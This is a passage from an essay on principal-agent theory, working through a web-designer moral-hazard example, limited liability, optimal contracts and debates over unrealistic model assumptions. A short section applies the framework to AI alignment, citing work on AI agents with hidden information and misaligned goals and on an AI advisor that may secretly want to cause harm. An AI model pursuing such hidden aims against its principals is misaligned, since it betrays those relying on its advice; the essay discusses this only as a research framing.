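# Principal-agent theorems and real interactions: when results from idealised models hold

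## The principal-agent model and what its theorems say

Principal-agent theory is the economics of delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who has his own interests and does or knows things that the principal cannot see. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the examples of a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, and a company's board and its chief executive. Since the 1970s economists have modelled such situations mathematically and proved theorems about which contract serves the principal best, how much she loses by not seeing what the agent does, and when she loses nothing.

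The proofs typically assume that both sides know each other's preferences, that a court enforces whatever they sign, and that the principal has a complete list of the things the agent might do. Few real interactions meet these assumptions. People still use the theorems, lately to predict how AI systems will behave when they act on someone's behalf. Whether that use is justified is a harder question than whether the proofs are correct.

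Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue in *The Theory of Incentives I* that delegation causes problems only when the principal and agent have conflicting objectives and the agent has private information. If the agent wanted exactly what the principal wants, the two would only have to coordinate. If the agent had different aims but no private information, the principal could specify what the agent must do and check that it was done. When both conditions hold, the relationship has a cost, which Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to AI systems.

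### Hiring a web designer

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) starts with a website owner who hires a designer through an online freelancing platform for a fixed fee. The owner is the principal and the designer is the agent. She benefits from good work, but he bears the effort, and she cannot tell how hard he worked. Because the fee is fixed, only his conscience gives him a reason to take care. Economists call his effort a hidden action and the problem it causes moral hazard, a term from insurance.

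The owner can see what happens afterwards, such as the number of visitors or the sales the site brings in. In economics, a contract is a rule that sets the designer's pay based on results like these, which a judge must also be able to observe. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), gives the example of a client who promises a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 otherwise. No court could enforce the deal, even if both of them know how good the haircut was.

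The designer may also know something about himself that the owner does not, such as that he lacks skill. This hidden information is a separate problem because it exists before they sign a contract. Rasmusen classifies the cases by who knows what, and when. An employer faces moral hazard when she knows a worker's ability but cannot see his effort. She faces adverse selection when the worker knows his own ability from the start and she does not. The basic theorems concern hidden action, such as unseen effort.

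### The model

The principal moves first and offers a take-it-or-leave-it contract. If the agent accepts, he chooses an action that takes effort and that the principal does not see. The action affects the probability of each outcome but does not determine which one occurs. Both then observe the outcome, and the principal pays what the contract specifies for it.

Write c(a) for the cost of action a, p(x | a) for the probability of outcome x when the agent takes action a, and s(x) for the pay after outcome x. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one who cares only about the average amount of money he ends up with, then expects

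V(a) = Σ p(x | a) · s(x) − c(a),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Let U be the value of his outside option, the best he could get elsewhere. If the principal wants him to take some particular action a*, the contract has to satisfy two constraints:

V(a*) ≥ U (participation)

V(a*) ≥ V(a) for every other action a (incentive compatibility)

Participation means that the agent is willing to sign the contract. Incentive compatibility means that once he has signed, with nobody watching, he can't do better by choosing a different action from the one the principal wants. The principal looks for the contract that leaves her the most money while meeting both constraints. Holmström's version allows for an agent who dislikes risk, so it replaces s(x) with a utility function u(s(x)), and the two constraints keep their form.

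Without the incentive constraint, the solution is the first-best, which is the best outcome if the principal could observe the agent's action and write it into the contract. Adding the constraint gives the second-best. Rasmusen defines the cost of the agency problem as the difference in welfare between the two.

Grossman and Hart showed in 1983 that the second-best can be found by working out the cheapest contract that would get the agent to choose each action, then comparing what each action would leave the principal. With finitely many actions and outcomes, finding each contract is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, as Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*.

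The principal can make this calculation only because she knows the model's parameters. Georgiadis (2022) writes in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* that in the standard set-up, "All parameters are common knowledge". Economists call this complete information, meaning that everyone knows the rules and everyone's payoffs, and knows that everyone knows them, even though the agent's action stays hidden. Holmström points out the odd result that the principal is never in doubt about what the agent did, since she can work out his best response to the contract in advance. She still ties his pay to results because he would slack if she didn't.

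### A bonus of 25

Suppose the new website either succeeds, which is worth 100 to the owner, or fails, which is worth nothing. High effort costs the designer 10 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Low effort costs him nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. His outside option is worth 0, and both are risk-neutral.

If the owner could see the agent's effort, she would write high effort into the contract, because it creates a total value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 0.4 × 100 = 40 for low effort. She would pay him 10 for it and keep 70, an outcome called the first-best.

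Now hide the effort, and add limited liability, the condition that the agent never has to pay the principal, so that no payment in the contract can fall below zero. Let the owner pay s after success and f after failure. The designer prefers high effort if

0.8s + 0.2f − 10 ≥ 0.4s + 0.6f,

which simplifies to s − f ≥ 25. High effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so success has to be worth at least 10 / 0.4 = 25 more to him than failure does. The cheapest way to open that gap without a negative payment is f = 0 and s = 25. (At exactly 25 he is indifferent. By convention he then does what the owner prefers, on the grounds that a cent more would settle it.)

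The designer now expects 0.8 × 25 = 20 in pay. His effort costs him 10, leaving a surplus of 10. This is his agency rent, the amount he receives beyond the cost of his effort and the value of his next best option. The owner expects 80 − 20 = 60, which is 10 less than the first-best but more than the 40 she would get by paying nothing and accepting low effort.

The designer earns a rent because he can succeed by luck. If he signed this contract and then did nothing, he would still collect 25 with probability 0.4. Idleness is therefore worth 10 to him, and high effort must be worth at least as much after subtracting its cost. In general, if effort costs c and the probability of success is p_H under high effort and p_L under low effort, the smallest bonus that induces high effort is c / (p_H − p_L), and the rent is p_L times that bonus. Both grow as the two probabilities approach each other.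 If low effort succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, inducing high effort would take a bonus of 50 and leave a rent of 30, and the owner would do better to accept low effort.

No value has been lost so far, since the total is still 70, split 60 to 10. Di Tillio's *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* has a textbook example of the same result, in which a minimum wage of 100 euros lowers a firm's profit by 75 euros and raises the worker's surplus by the same amount. Value is lost only when the rent deters the principal from contracting. In Di Tillio's example, that happens when the firm could earn between 1800 and 1875 euros without contracting. In the website case, it happens when the owner could spend her time on something else worth between 60 and 70.

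It also happens when success is worth less. High effort has a real cost of 10 and adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so it is worth having whenever success is worth more than 25. But the owner has to pay 20 on average to get it, so she does so only if success is worth more than 50. Between 25 and 50, she settles for low effort. With success worth just under 50, she gets about 20 from a project that could have produced about 30.

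Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa prove in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* that the worst-case ratio of the welfare available to the welfare the parties reach equals the number of effort levels. The proof assumes the monotone likelihood-ratio property, which roughly means that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher effort. With two effort levels the bound is 2, and the ratio in the website example reaches 1.5.

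### Selling the project

Without limited liability, the owner can sell the project to the designer for 70. He pays her up front and keeps the 100 if the site succeeds. With low effort he would expect 40 − 70 = −30. With high effort he expects 80 − 10 − 70 = 0, which equals his outside option, so he accepts and works hard. She gets 70 whether or not the site succeeds, and he earns no rent, even though the owner still cannot observe his effort.

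Stole (1993) includes a short general proof in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*. The contract gives the agent the whole monetary result x minus a fixed price k, so his expected payoff is E[x | a] − k − c(a). Since k does not depend on his action, he picks the action that maximises E[x | a] − c(a), which is the total surplus. He therefore chooses the first-best action in his own interest, and the principal sets k so that the agent is only just willing to accept.

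The owner can get the same result as a complete sale from any contract that pays the designer 10 on average and at least 25 more after success than after failure. For example, she could pay the designer 15 after success and charge the designer 10 after failure.

| Arrangement | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Designer's net gain | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, flat fee | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
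| Effort hidden, limited liability | 25 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Effort hidden, smallest sufficient fine | 15 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, project sold for 70 | 30 | −70 | 0 | 70 |

According to Holmström, hiding the action causes no loss in three cases. The first is risk-neutrality. The second is the absence of uncertainty, since the outcome then reveals the action. In the third, some outcomes are possible only if the agent misbehaved. Rasmusen illustrates the third case with a Broadway producer who may embezzle from the investors. If he is honest, the production either loses 100 or earns 500. If he embezzles, it either loses 100 or earns 100. Earnings of 100 therefore prove theft, so the investors can impose a ruinous penalty in that event and pay him a flat wage in every other. Under this contract he does better after a loss of 100 than after a profit of 100, because the investors are paying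 for honesty.

Rasmusen also gives two reasons why selling the project often fails. The agent may not have the money, or he may dislike risk, and these are the same reasons producers go to investors. If he lacks the money, limited liability and the rent return. If he is a risk-averse designer whose income varies with the site's success, he wants extra pay for bearing that risk. Di Tillio notes that this pay only compensates him for the discomfort, so it is a loss to the owner that leaves the designer no better off.

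The best contract then has to trade incentives against insurance. Holmström gives the exact terms for the case of two actions:

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

Here f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the likelihoods of outcome x under high and low effort, u′ is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from one more unit of money, and λ and μ are positive constants that come from the participation and incentive constraints. Pay depends on the outcome only through the likelihood ratio, not through how much the outcome is worth to the principal. The agent gets more than the flat wage after outcomes that are more likely under high effort, and less after outcomes that are more likely under low effort.

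The informativeness principle follows from this. An additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries additional information about what the agent did. Holmström and Shavell published this result separately in 1979, and Holmström illustrated it with insurance deductibles. If locking the door affects whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the householder should bear a fixed sum per burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

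According to a 1991 theorem by Hermalin and Katz, as stated by Dütting and colleagues, no contract can induce an action if the agent could mix other actions to produce the same probability of each outcome at lower cost. For example, if nothing the owner measures depends on careful security checks, no bonus, however large, will get the web designer to do them.

### Three questions about a theorem

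The designer earns a rent of 10 under one theorem and no rent under the other. Both results are correct. The project is the same and his effort is hidden in both, so the theorems differ only in whether they allow him to end up out of pocket. This example separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

The proofs of both results are valid, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Validity means that the conclusion holds wherever the premises do, but a valid proof doesn't show where the premises hold.

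Whether the premises are true here depends on facts about this designer and this owner, which more mathematics will not settle. If the designer has savings and the platform lets clients collect penalties, the result with no rent may describe their case. If he lives from one job to the next, the result with the rent is the better guide.

The most important question in practice is whether the conclusion survives when the premises are only roughly true, because economists seldom believe their premises to the letter. Many premises are idealisations, assumptions known to be false that keep a model tractable or isolate one factor. The answer varies even within this small example. Suppose the designer can afford to lose only 9, a little less than the 10 that the smallest fine requires. The owner then charges him 9 after failure and pays him 16 after success, which leaves him a rent of 1, so the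 slightly false premise makes the conclusion only slightly wrong.

Now suppose that the owner has misjudged the agent's cost of effort, which is 10.1 and not 10. The bonus of 25 no longer makes high effort worthwhile, so he switches to low effort. Her expected gain drops from 60 to 0.4 × 75 = 30, halved by an error of one per cent. Dütting and colleagues list among the general drawbacks of optimal contracts that they rely on perfect knowledge of costs and odds and are sensitive to small perturbations. A bonus of 26 would have protected the owner and cost her only 0.8 more on average, but it is not the optimal contract under the theorem.

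Selling the project to the designer is less sensitive to the same mistake. A designer whose effort costs 10.1 would refuse a price of 70, but at 69 he would accept and work hard, because once he owns the project his choice of effort no longer depends on what the original owner believes about him.

### Why alignment researchers took up the model

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them want. In a standard version, developers specify a system's objective badly or incompletely, so the system optimises something other than what they meant. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that economists, lawyers and political scientists already knew this as the principal-agent problem. It traces the economists' framework into several lines of alignment research, including cooperative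 inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to work out a person's goals while acting for them, and an account that treats designing AI as writing incomplete contracts.

The information gap also arises with AI agents. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, someone who lets an AI agent do the purchasing sees the forty orders it placed but not the reasoning behind them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents with hidden information and misaligned goals are structurally equivalent to the principal-agent problem in economics. The comparison is also of commercial interest. Dütting and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge for their models by the token (a fragment of text) or by subscription, and suggest that a brand might instead pay an AI marketing agent by results.

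The bonus of 25 works because the owner knows that the designer wants money and dislikes effort. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that classic principal-agent models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a human designer takes advice from an AI that knows the true odds, but the designer doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or to do harm. According to the paper, economic theory has only recently started to study such cases.

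## How an unrealistic model can inform us about real cases

*Friend or Foe* drops one unrealistic assumption but keeps others. Every principal-agent model contains some, as modellers know. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how such models can teach us anything. Each answer requires the user of a theorem to look for different evidence.

The claim that an agent who cannot be fined earns a rent is useful for comparing them. In the website example, the designer's rent was 10. The model used to calculate it has two levels of effort, two outcomes, a designer who cares only about money and effort, and an owner who knows all the probabilities.

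### Three kinds of false assumption

Some assumptions leave out a factor because it is too small to matter. Galileo's law, that a falling body covers a distance of ½gt² in time t, holds exactly only in a vacuum, yet it works well for a cannonball. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki follows the philosopher Alan Musgrave in rewording such an assumption as the claim its user intends, so the false claim "there is no air" becomes the true claim "air resistance makes a negligible difference to this cannonball". The reworded claim would be false for a feather, so the simple law doesn't apply there. The website model leaves out any fee the platform charges to transfer money, and this omission is harmless in the same way if the fee is a few cents.

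Other assumptions remove a factor that does matter, so that the modeller can isolate the effect of one cause. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, call these Galilean assumptions, a term they take from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. The website model, for example, assumes that the designer takes no pride in his work. Suppose instead that his pride in doing the job well is worth 4 to him. His net cost of high effort is then only 6, the smallest sufficient bonus falls from 25 to 15, and his rent falls from 10 to 6. He still earns a rent for the same reason as before, because he could collect the bonus by luck.

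Modellers make tractability assumptions only so that they can solve the mathematics. Kuorikoski and colleagues give an example from Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. Krugman assumed that a fraction of any shipment of manufactured goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry. In the website model, the restriction to exactly two levels of effort is a tractability assumption, and the modeller hopes that it makes no difference.

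The modeller means the remaining assumptions to be true, and Kuorikoski and colleagues call these substantial assumptions. In this model, they are that the owner cannot see the designer's effort, that an idle designer sometimes succeeds anyway, and that the owner cannot take money from the designer.

### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman (1953) gives the answer that most economists know, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He points out that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone would leave out eye colour and keep the traders' costs, but traders have both, so observing them can't justify the choice. The only way we know that costs matter is that predictions get worse when we ignore them. He concludes that a theory is realistic enough if it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, or better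 than its rivals.

A false assumption can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. Friedman expected that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors with identical products would roughly predict the effect of a permanent tax rise on retail prices. The same assumption wrongly predicts how the companies responded to price controls in the Second World War. Costs had risen and the legal price had not, so perfect competitors would have cut production. Production rose substantially, which Friedman attributed to each firm's wish to keep its market share and the value of its brand.

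Friedman would count a successful prediction about behaviour as evidence for the rent claim. If the claim is right, freelancers whom clients cannot fine should earn more than the least they would accept, so they should compete for such jobs and be slow to leave them. Among jobs where clients pay for high effort, the excess should be greater where idle freelancers succeed more often. The claim would also have to predict behaviour better than rival explanations, such as that these freelancers are more skilled. Friedman would give little weight to a survey in which clients explained how they set pay, because he thought such surveys about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

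Mäki objects that Friedman confuses leaving things out with getting things wrong. No theory can describe everything about the wheat market, but it doesn't follow that a theory may misdescribe what traders want. Mäki also thinks many economists took from Friedman's essay only the part they liked, that unrealistic assumptions are fine, and forgot the part about predictive success.

A record of successful predictions is also of limited practical use, because it covers only the kinds of case that someone has already tested. Anyone who wants to apply the rent theorem to a new kind of agent has to judge whether the new case is enough like the old ones, which still requires looking at the assumptions.

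### Isolating a cause

Mäki argues in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems* (2009) that a model works like a laboratory experiment. A theorist assumes away interfering factors, much as a chemist purifies a sample to remove contaminants. For example, an astronomer may study the sun and one planet as if no other planets pulled on either. The astronomer knows this is false but can still learn something true about the gravity between the two. For Mäki, whether a theory is true depends on what it is about, so false assumptions about other things don't make it false.

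On this reading, the rent claim is about the effect of one cause, the agent's chance of collecting a bonus without working for it. It doesn't predict any particular designer's income. Supporting the claim would take evidence that this cause operates in real cases: that idle designers sometimes collect bonuses, that designers know this, and that clients have to offer more because of it. A designer who earned no rent would not refute the claim if some other cause had cancelled the effect.

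This makes the claim easy to protect, perhaps too easy, because a defender can always blame another cause when no rent is found. That excuse is worth something only if the defender names the other cause and somebody can check for it.

### Credible worlds and analogies

Robert Sugden, an economist who builds such models himself, thinks modellers invent a world and then argue from it to ours, rather than starting from the real world and removing details. His main example in *Credible Worlds* (2000) is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Each owner knows the quality of his own car, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero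 upwards, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to an owner and 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for that, so no cars are sold at any price.

Sugden notes that Akerlof offered almost no evidence about real used cars, not even that owners know more than buyers. The model's result is also too strong, since people do buy used cars. Economists still regard the paper as a major contribution, and Sugden tries to explain why. He reads it as claiming that sellers often know more than buyers, that bad products often drive out good ones, and that the first causes the second. Informal examples support the first two claims. The model supports the third, but only by showing the cause at work in an invented world, so readers have to infer by induction that it also works in the real one. Sugden thinks this inference is safer the more credible the invented world is, meaning that it could have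 been real, given what we know about how causes work.

By this standard, the website model is credible in parts. Most people have met someone who works less hard when nobody is watching. It is less believable that an owner would know that an idle designer succeeds with a probability of exactly 0.4. Sugden's account therefore supports the claim that there is a rent more than it supports any figure for its size. Real cases with the same pattern would strengthen that claim.

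Mäki thinks he and Sugden mostly agree. Sugden's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a board. A coin moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and even such mild preferences tend to produce sharply separated blocks. Mäki replies that inventing this toy city is itself a way of isolating a cause, because it leaves out zoning, large price differences and collective action.

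*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) suggests that part of what economists know consists of cases rather than general rules. A model is a "theoretical case", with the same status as a data set or an experiment. Someone drafting a new contract compares it with the cases they know, much as a lawyer compares a dispute with precedents. On this view, the website example is one case in favour of the rent claim, and a study of a firm that cannot fine its workers might be another. A firm whose workers earned no rent would add another case for comparison without refuting the claim.

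This explains why false assumptions don't much trouble economists. But the user still has to decide which similarities count, and that is the hard part. Two freelance contracts can be alike except that one of the freelancers has savings, and that difference alone can remove the rent.

In *Economics* (2018), Gilboa and colleagues write that theory can also be used to show where an argument is weak. Suppose someone argues that a client who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will always push the freelancer's gain down to zero. The website model is a counterexample, because the owner makes such an offer and still leaves the designer a gain of 10. The argument is therefore invalid as it stands, even if no real designer resembles the one in the model.

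### When the conclusion comes from the model's structure

Cartwright accepts that isolating a cause is a good method, but doubts that economic models manage it. Galileo could roll balls down a smooth plane and observe the result. Economists have to derive the result, and they have few general principles to derive it from, so they add structure to the model, such as a specific number of agents or form of utility function, until they can reach a conclusion. Cartwright argued in "The Vanity of Rigour in Economics" (2006) that the conclusion may then come from the added structure and not from the cause the economist meant to isolate. Kuorikoski and colleagues report her complaint that economists rarely check the assumptions that most need checking.

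The claim that an agent who cannot be fined earns a rent holds only if his alternatives are poor enough. The website model sets the designer's outside option at 0, which looks like a bookkeeping convention, but the rent depends on it. Suppose instead that he could make 4 elsewhere, after the cost of his effort. The bonus of 25 still leaves him with 10, but that is now only 6 more than he could make elsewhere. If he could make 10 elsewhere, the rent disappears. If he could make 12, the owner has to add 2 to his average pay to get him to sign, and he again earns no rent.

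### Agreement between models

Kuorikoski and colleagues answer Cartwright's worry by pointing out that, after a model is published, other economists derive its result again from different assumptions. If the result still follows, it probably did not depend on the first model's particular false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins expressed this idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

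Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues did this with Krugman's model by replacing its iceberg transport costs with linear ones and changing the formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still clustered under the same broad conditions. The new assumptions were no more realistic than the old ones, but they were wrong in a different way. Later, Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse added a cost for transporting farm goods, and when that cost was high, industry stayed dispersed. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this to reveal another real cause, which Krugman had assumed away, rather than a failure of the original model.

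Sugden objects that robustness analysis only compares models with each other and so cannot tell us about the world. The reply is that we don't trust all of a model's assumptions equally. Suppose we have good reason to believe that effort is hidden, but no reason to believe that it has exactly two levels. Finding that the result needs only the first assumption then gives us more reason to expect the result in real cases. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, describe modelling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a check on how reliable that inference is.

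The rent claim does well on this test, because a short proof dispenses with most of the website model. Let a* be the action that the principal wants, and let a₀ be idleness, which costs the agent nothing. In the notation used earlier, incentive compatibility requires

V(a*) ≥ V(a₀) = Σ p(x | a₀) · s(x).

Under limited liability no payment s(x) is negative, so the sum cannot be negative. It is positive whenever an idle agent has some chance of an outcome that carries a payment. The agent's gain is then positive, and if the sum exceeds his outside option, he earns a rent. The proof holds for any number of actions and outcomes and for any probabilities. It also shows that the rent can vanish if an idle agent is never paid or if the agent's outside option is good enough. Kuorikoski and colleagues think that proofs this general are the exception, and that economists usually can only try a few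 alternative assumptions.

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they regard as a way to discover hypotheses, not confirm them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni respond to two of their arguments in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). One is that a robust theorem cannot specify a causal mechanism. The other is that models are seldom independent enough for their agreement to mean much.

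The argument about independence applies to the short proof above because the proof, though general, still assumes an agent who compares his payoffs and picks the highest. If conscience or habit keeps real agents working when idleness would pay better, every version of the theorem goes wrong in the same way, so agreement between the versions doesn't show that the theorem holds for real agents. Kuorikoski and colleagues themselves mention a precedent in biology, where many different models agreed that group selection has no effect. The philosopher William Wimsatt traced that agreement to a bias that all the models shared.

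The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kuorikoski and colleagues had already granted in 2010 that robustness analysis is not empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. It can show that a result doesn't depend on the number of effort levels in the model, but researchers still have to find out whether real agents behave in the way that all versions of the model assume.

### Hypotheses and policy advice

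In Alexandrova's own account, models have a smaller role than in any of the others. She developed it by studying the US government's radio spectrum auctions of the 1990s. The theorists' models did not match the auction the government needed, and the designers relied heavily on laboratory experiments to learn which rules worked together. She concluded that a model supplies only a hypothesis, of the form "in some situations of this kind, this cause has this effect", and that experiments have to show which situations those are.

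By her standard, the rent theorem is no evidence that real agents earn rents, but it suggests what to test. An experimenter could allow fines in one group and forbid them in another, keep everything else the same, and compare what the agents earn. A difference would support the claim for settings like the one in the experiment.

In *Chameleons* (2020), Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer criticises models whose assumptions have only dubious connections to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply to it uncritically. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how this happens. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model" with assumptions realistic enough that no one dismisses them out of hand. Others begin to write "Q shows that X", which is short for "X follows from Q's assumptions", and some readers come to treat X as a fact about the economy.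 When a critic attacks the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X stands until the data refute it. People thus use the model to guide policy until someone challenges it, and then defend it as a mere exercise.

Suppose a regulator bans platforms from fining freelancers and cites the rent theorem to predict that freelancers will be better off. A critic points out that good designers have other clients who would pay them just as well. The regulator cannot reply that every model simplifies, because the result depends on what the model assumes designers could earn elsewhere. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could prove it by setting this outside option at 10. The prediction can fail even within the website model. An owner whose site is worth between 25 and 50 would stop paying for high effort after the ban, and her designer would gain nothing.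 Friedman's essay does not help the regulator either, because Friedman excused unrealistic assumptions only in theories that had predicted well, and the regulator has not yet tested any prediction.

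## How small changes in assumptions change the best contract

The regulator's prediction depended on one number, the amount the designer could earn elsewhere. The best contract can depend on much finer details, such as the exact odds of a disastrous month or whether the agent can see how he is doing before the month ends. Several of the classic theorems are this sensitive to their assumptions, and economists have since looked for contracts that don't depend on such details.

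### When an extra signal is worth using

The informativeness principle, under which a signal is worth using only if it adds information about what the agent did, looks sturdier than most. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the exact condition. Write f(x, y | a) for the probability of outcome x together with signal y when the agent takes action a. The signal is worthless if this probability splits into two factors,

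f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because the action then affects only the factor without y. Someone who knows x can learn nothing more about a from y. If no such split exists, some contract that uses y leaves both parties better off.

His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If an inspector can find out which part failed, the contract should pay the repairman more for the same running time when the fault lay in a part he doesn't look after. Surprisingly, the inspector's finding is worth using however noisy it is, because the principal can make a very small part of the pay depend on it, and even an agent who dislikes risk barely minds a risk that small.

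The proof of the informativeness principle requires an agent who dislikes risk and a principal who can write any contract she wants. Holmström himself remarked that an informative signal may be no use to a principal who has restricted herself to, say, linear contracts. The proof also uses the "first-order approach", which checks only that the agent gains nothing by changing his effort slightly. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, give an example of what this check can miss. A manager can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about shirking, but it is useless if the pet project is what tempts him, because he will be in the office anyway. They prove a modified version of the principle, in which a signal informative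 about every alternative action has value, except in coincidental cases where several temptations bind at once in particular proportions.

Limited liability causes a different problem, as the website example shows. Suppose that after the project fails, the owner can check whether the designer answered messages promptly. He does so with probability 0.6 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't, so the check is informative. But failure with prompt replies has probability 0.12 under high effort and 0.30 under low effort, so paying for it would reward low effort more than high effort. She also can't punish slow replies, because his pay after failure is already zero, so the best contract ignores the check. The same check is useful after a success. If she pays only for success with prompt replies, the bonus rises to about 36 but her average payment falls from 20 to about 17.

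Economists have used the principle to judge how executives are actually paid. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, cites a 2001 finding by Bertrand and Mullainathan that many chief executives earn more when their firms are merely lucky. Firms with a dominant shareholder reward luck less, which suggests that boards elsewhere are designing pay badly. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a board might tie pay to luck on purpose. Holmström points out that shielding oil executives from the oil price would distort their investment decisions.

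### A penalty that almost never falls

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, finished in 1975) considers an agent who dislikes risk and whose output equals effort plus normally distributed noise (a bell curve). Mirrlees proved that the principal can make the usual cost of trading off incentives against insurance as small as she likes. She pays a flat wage and threatens a severe punishment if output falls below some very low cut-off.

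Let q_H and q_L be the probabilities of punishment under high and low effort, and let c be the extra cost of high effort, in units of the agent's satisfaction. To make high effort worthwhile, the penalty must be at least c / (q_L − q_H). An agent who works hard will still suffer it occasionally through bad luck, so he expects to lose

q_H · c / (q_L − q_H) = c / (q_L / q_H − 1),

and the principal has to make this up in his wage. In the lower tail of a normal distribution, the ratio q_L / q_H grows without limit. As she lowers the cut-off, the expected loss therefore shrinks towards zero and she approaches the first-best. She never reaches it, because a still lower cut-off always does slightly better.

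The table shows the results for c = 10, when high effort raises average output by one standard deviation. The cut-offs are measured in standard deviations below an idle agent's average output.

| Cut-off | Hard worker's chance of punishment | Penalty needed | Hard worker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 44 | 74 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,600 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 in a billion | 35 million | 0.03 |

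Holmström calls the scheme "extremely unrealistic". It requires punishments that can always be made more severe, which limited liability rules out, and a court willing to enforce them. The agent must also respond sensibly to a one-in-a-billion chance of punishment.

The least obvious weakness is that the principal has to know the shape of the noise in a region where she has almost no data. Suppose the bell curve is right except that one job in a thousand ends in disaster whatever the agent does, for example because a data centre burns down. This error would hardly show in a thousand observations, but it makes a nearly perfect contract absurd. With the lowest cut-off in the table, it raises the hard worker's expected loss from 0.03 to about 35,000, for a job in which effort costs him 10.

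Other theorists excluded the scheme by assumption. In 1979, Holmström limited pay to a finite range, partly because an agent has only so much wealth to lose. In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumed a finite number of outcomes, each with some minimum probability whatever the agent does, so that no outcome could be almost conclusive proof of idleness.

### Theory predicts variety, and practice is plain

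With that assumption in place, Grossman and Hart found that the best contract can take almost any form. Pay need not even rise with output. The Royal Swedish Academy gives an example in which low effort reliably produces moderate output, while high effort does better on average but sometimes produces very little. The best contract may then pay less for moderate output than for very low output, much as the Broadway producer did better after a loss than after a suspicious profit.

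Holmström gives a subtler example, in which business is either good or bad and effort adds only a little to output. A fairly high result may then be strong evidence that the agent slacked in good times, and a lower one that he worked in bad times. According to Holmström, Grossman and Hart could prove only one thing about the contract's shape without further assumptions, which is that the agent's pay and the principal's take must move in the same direction for at least one step up in output.

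If we also assume that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort, the best contract pays more for higher output, though the exact pay curve still depends on the noise. Holmström concludes that the basic model cannot explain why piece rates are so common, because very different trades would need similar likelihood ratios for piece rates to be optimal in all of them.

Hart and Holmström admitted in a 1987 survey that real contracts are "surprisingly uniform across a wide range of circumstances", as quoted in Gottlieb and Moreira's *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2021). For example, procurement theory recommends offering suppliers a menu of contracts, but buyers rarely do. In construction, they mostly use variants of fixed-price or cost-plus-fee contracts.

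Eight years before that survey, Holmström had ended his paper by claiming that his theory explained the complexity of real contracts, with their clauses about strikes, accidents and natural disasters. Both observations can be right, because a contract may have many pages of contingencies but a pay formula that fits on one line. Economists are puzzled by the simplicity of the formula.

Gottlieb and Moreira can explain why menus of contracts are missing in practice. An agent who doesn't mind risk will pick whichever contract pays him most for what he intends to do, which is also the one that costs the principal most. If the only outcomes are success and failure and the agent has limited liability, the principal does better by offering everyone only the contract with the largest bonus. This doesn't explain why the single contract so often pays a constant share of output.

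### Why a salesperson gets a commission

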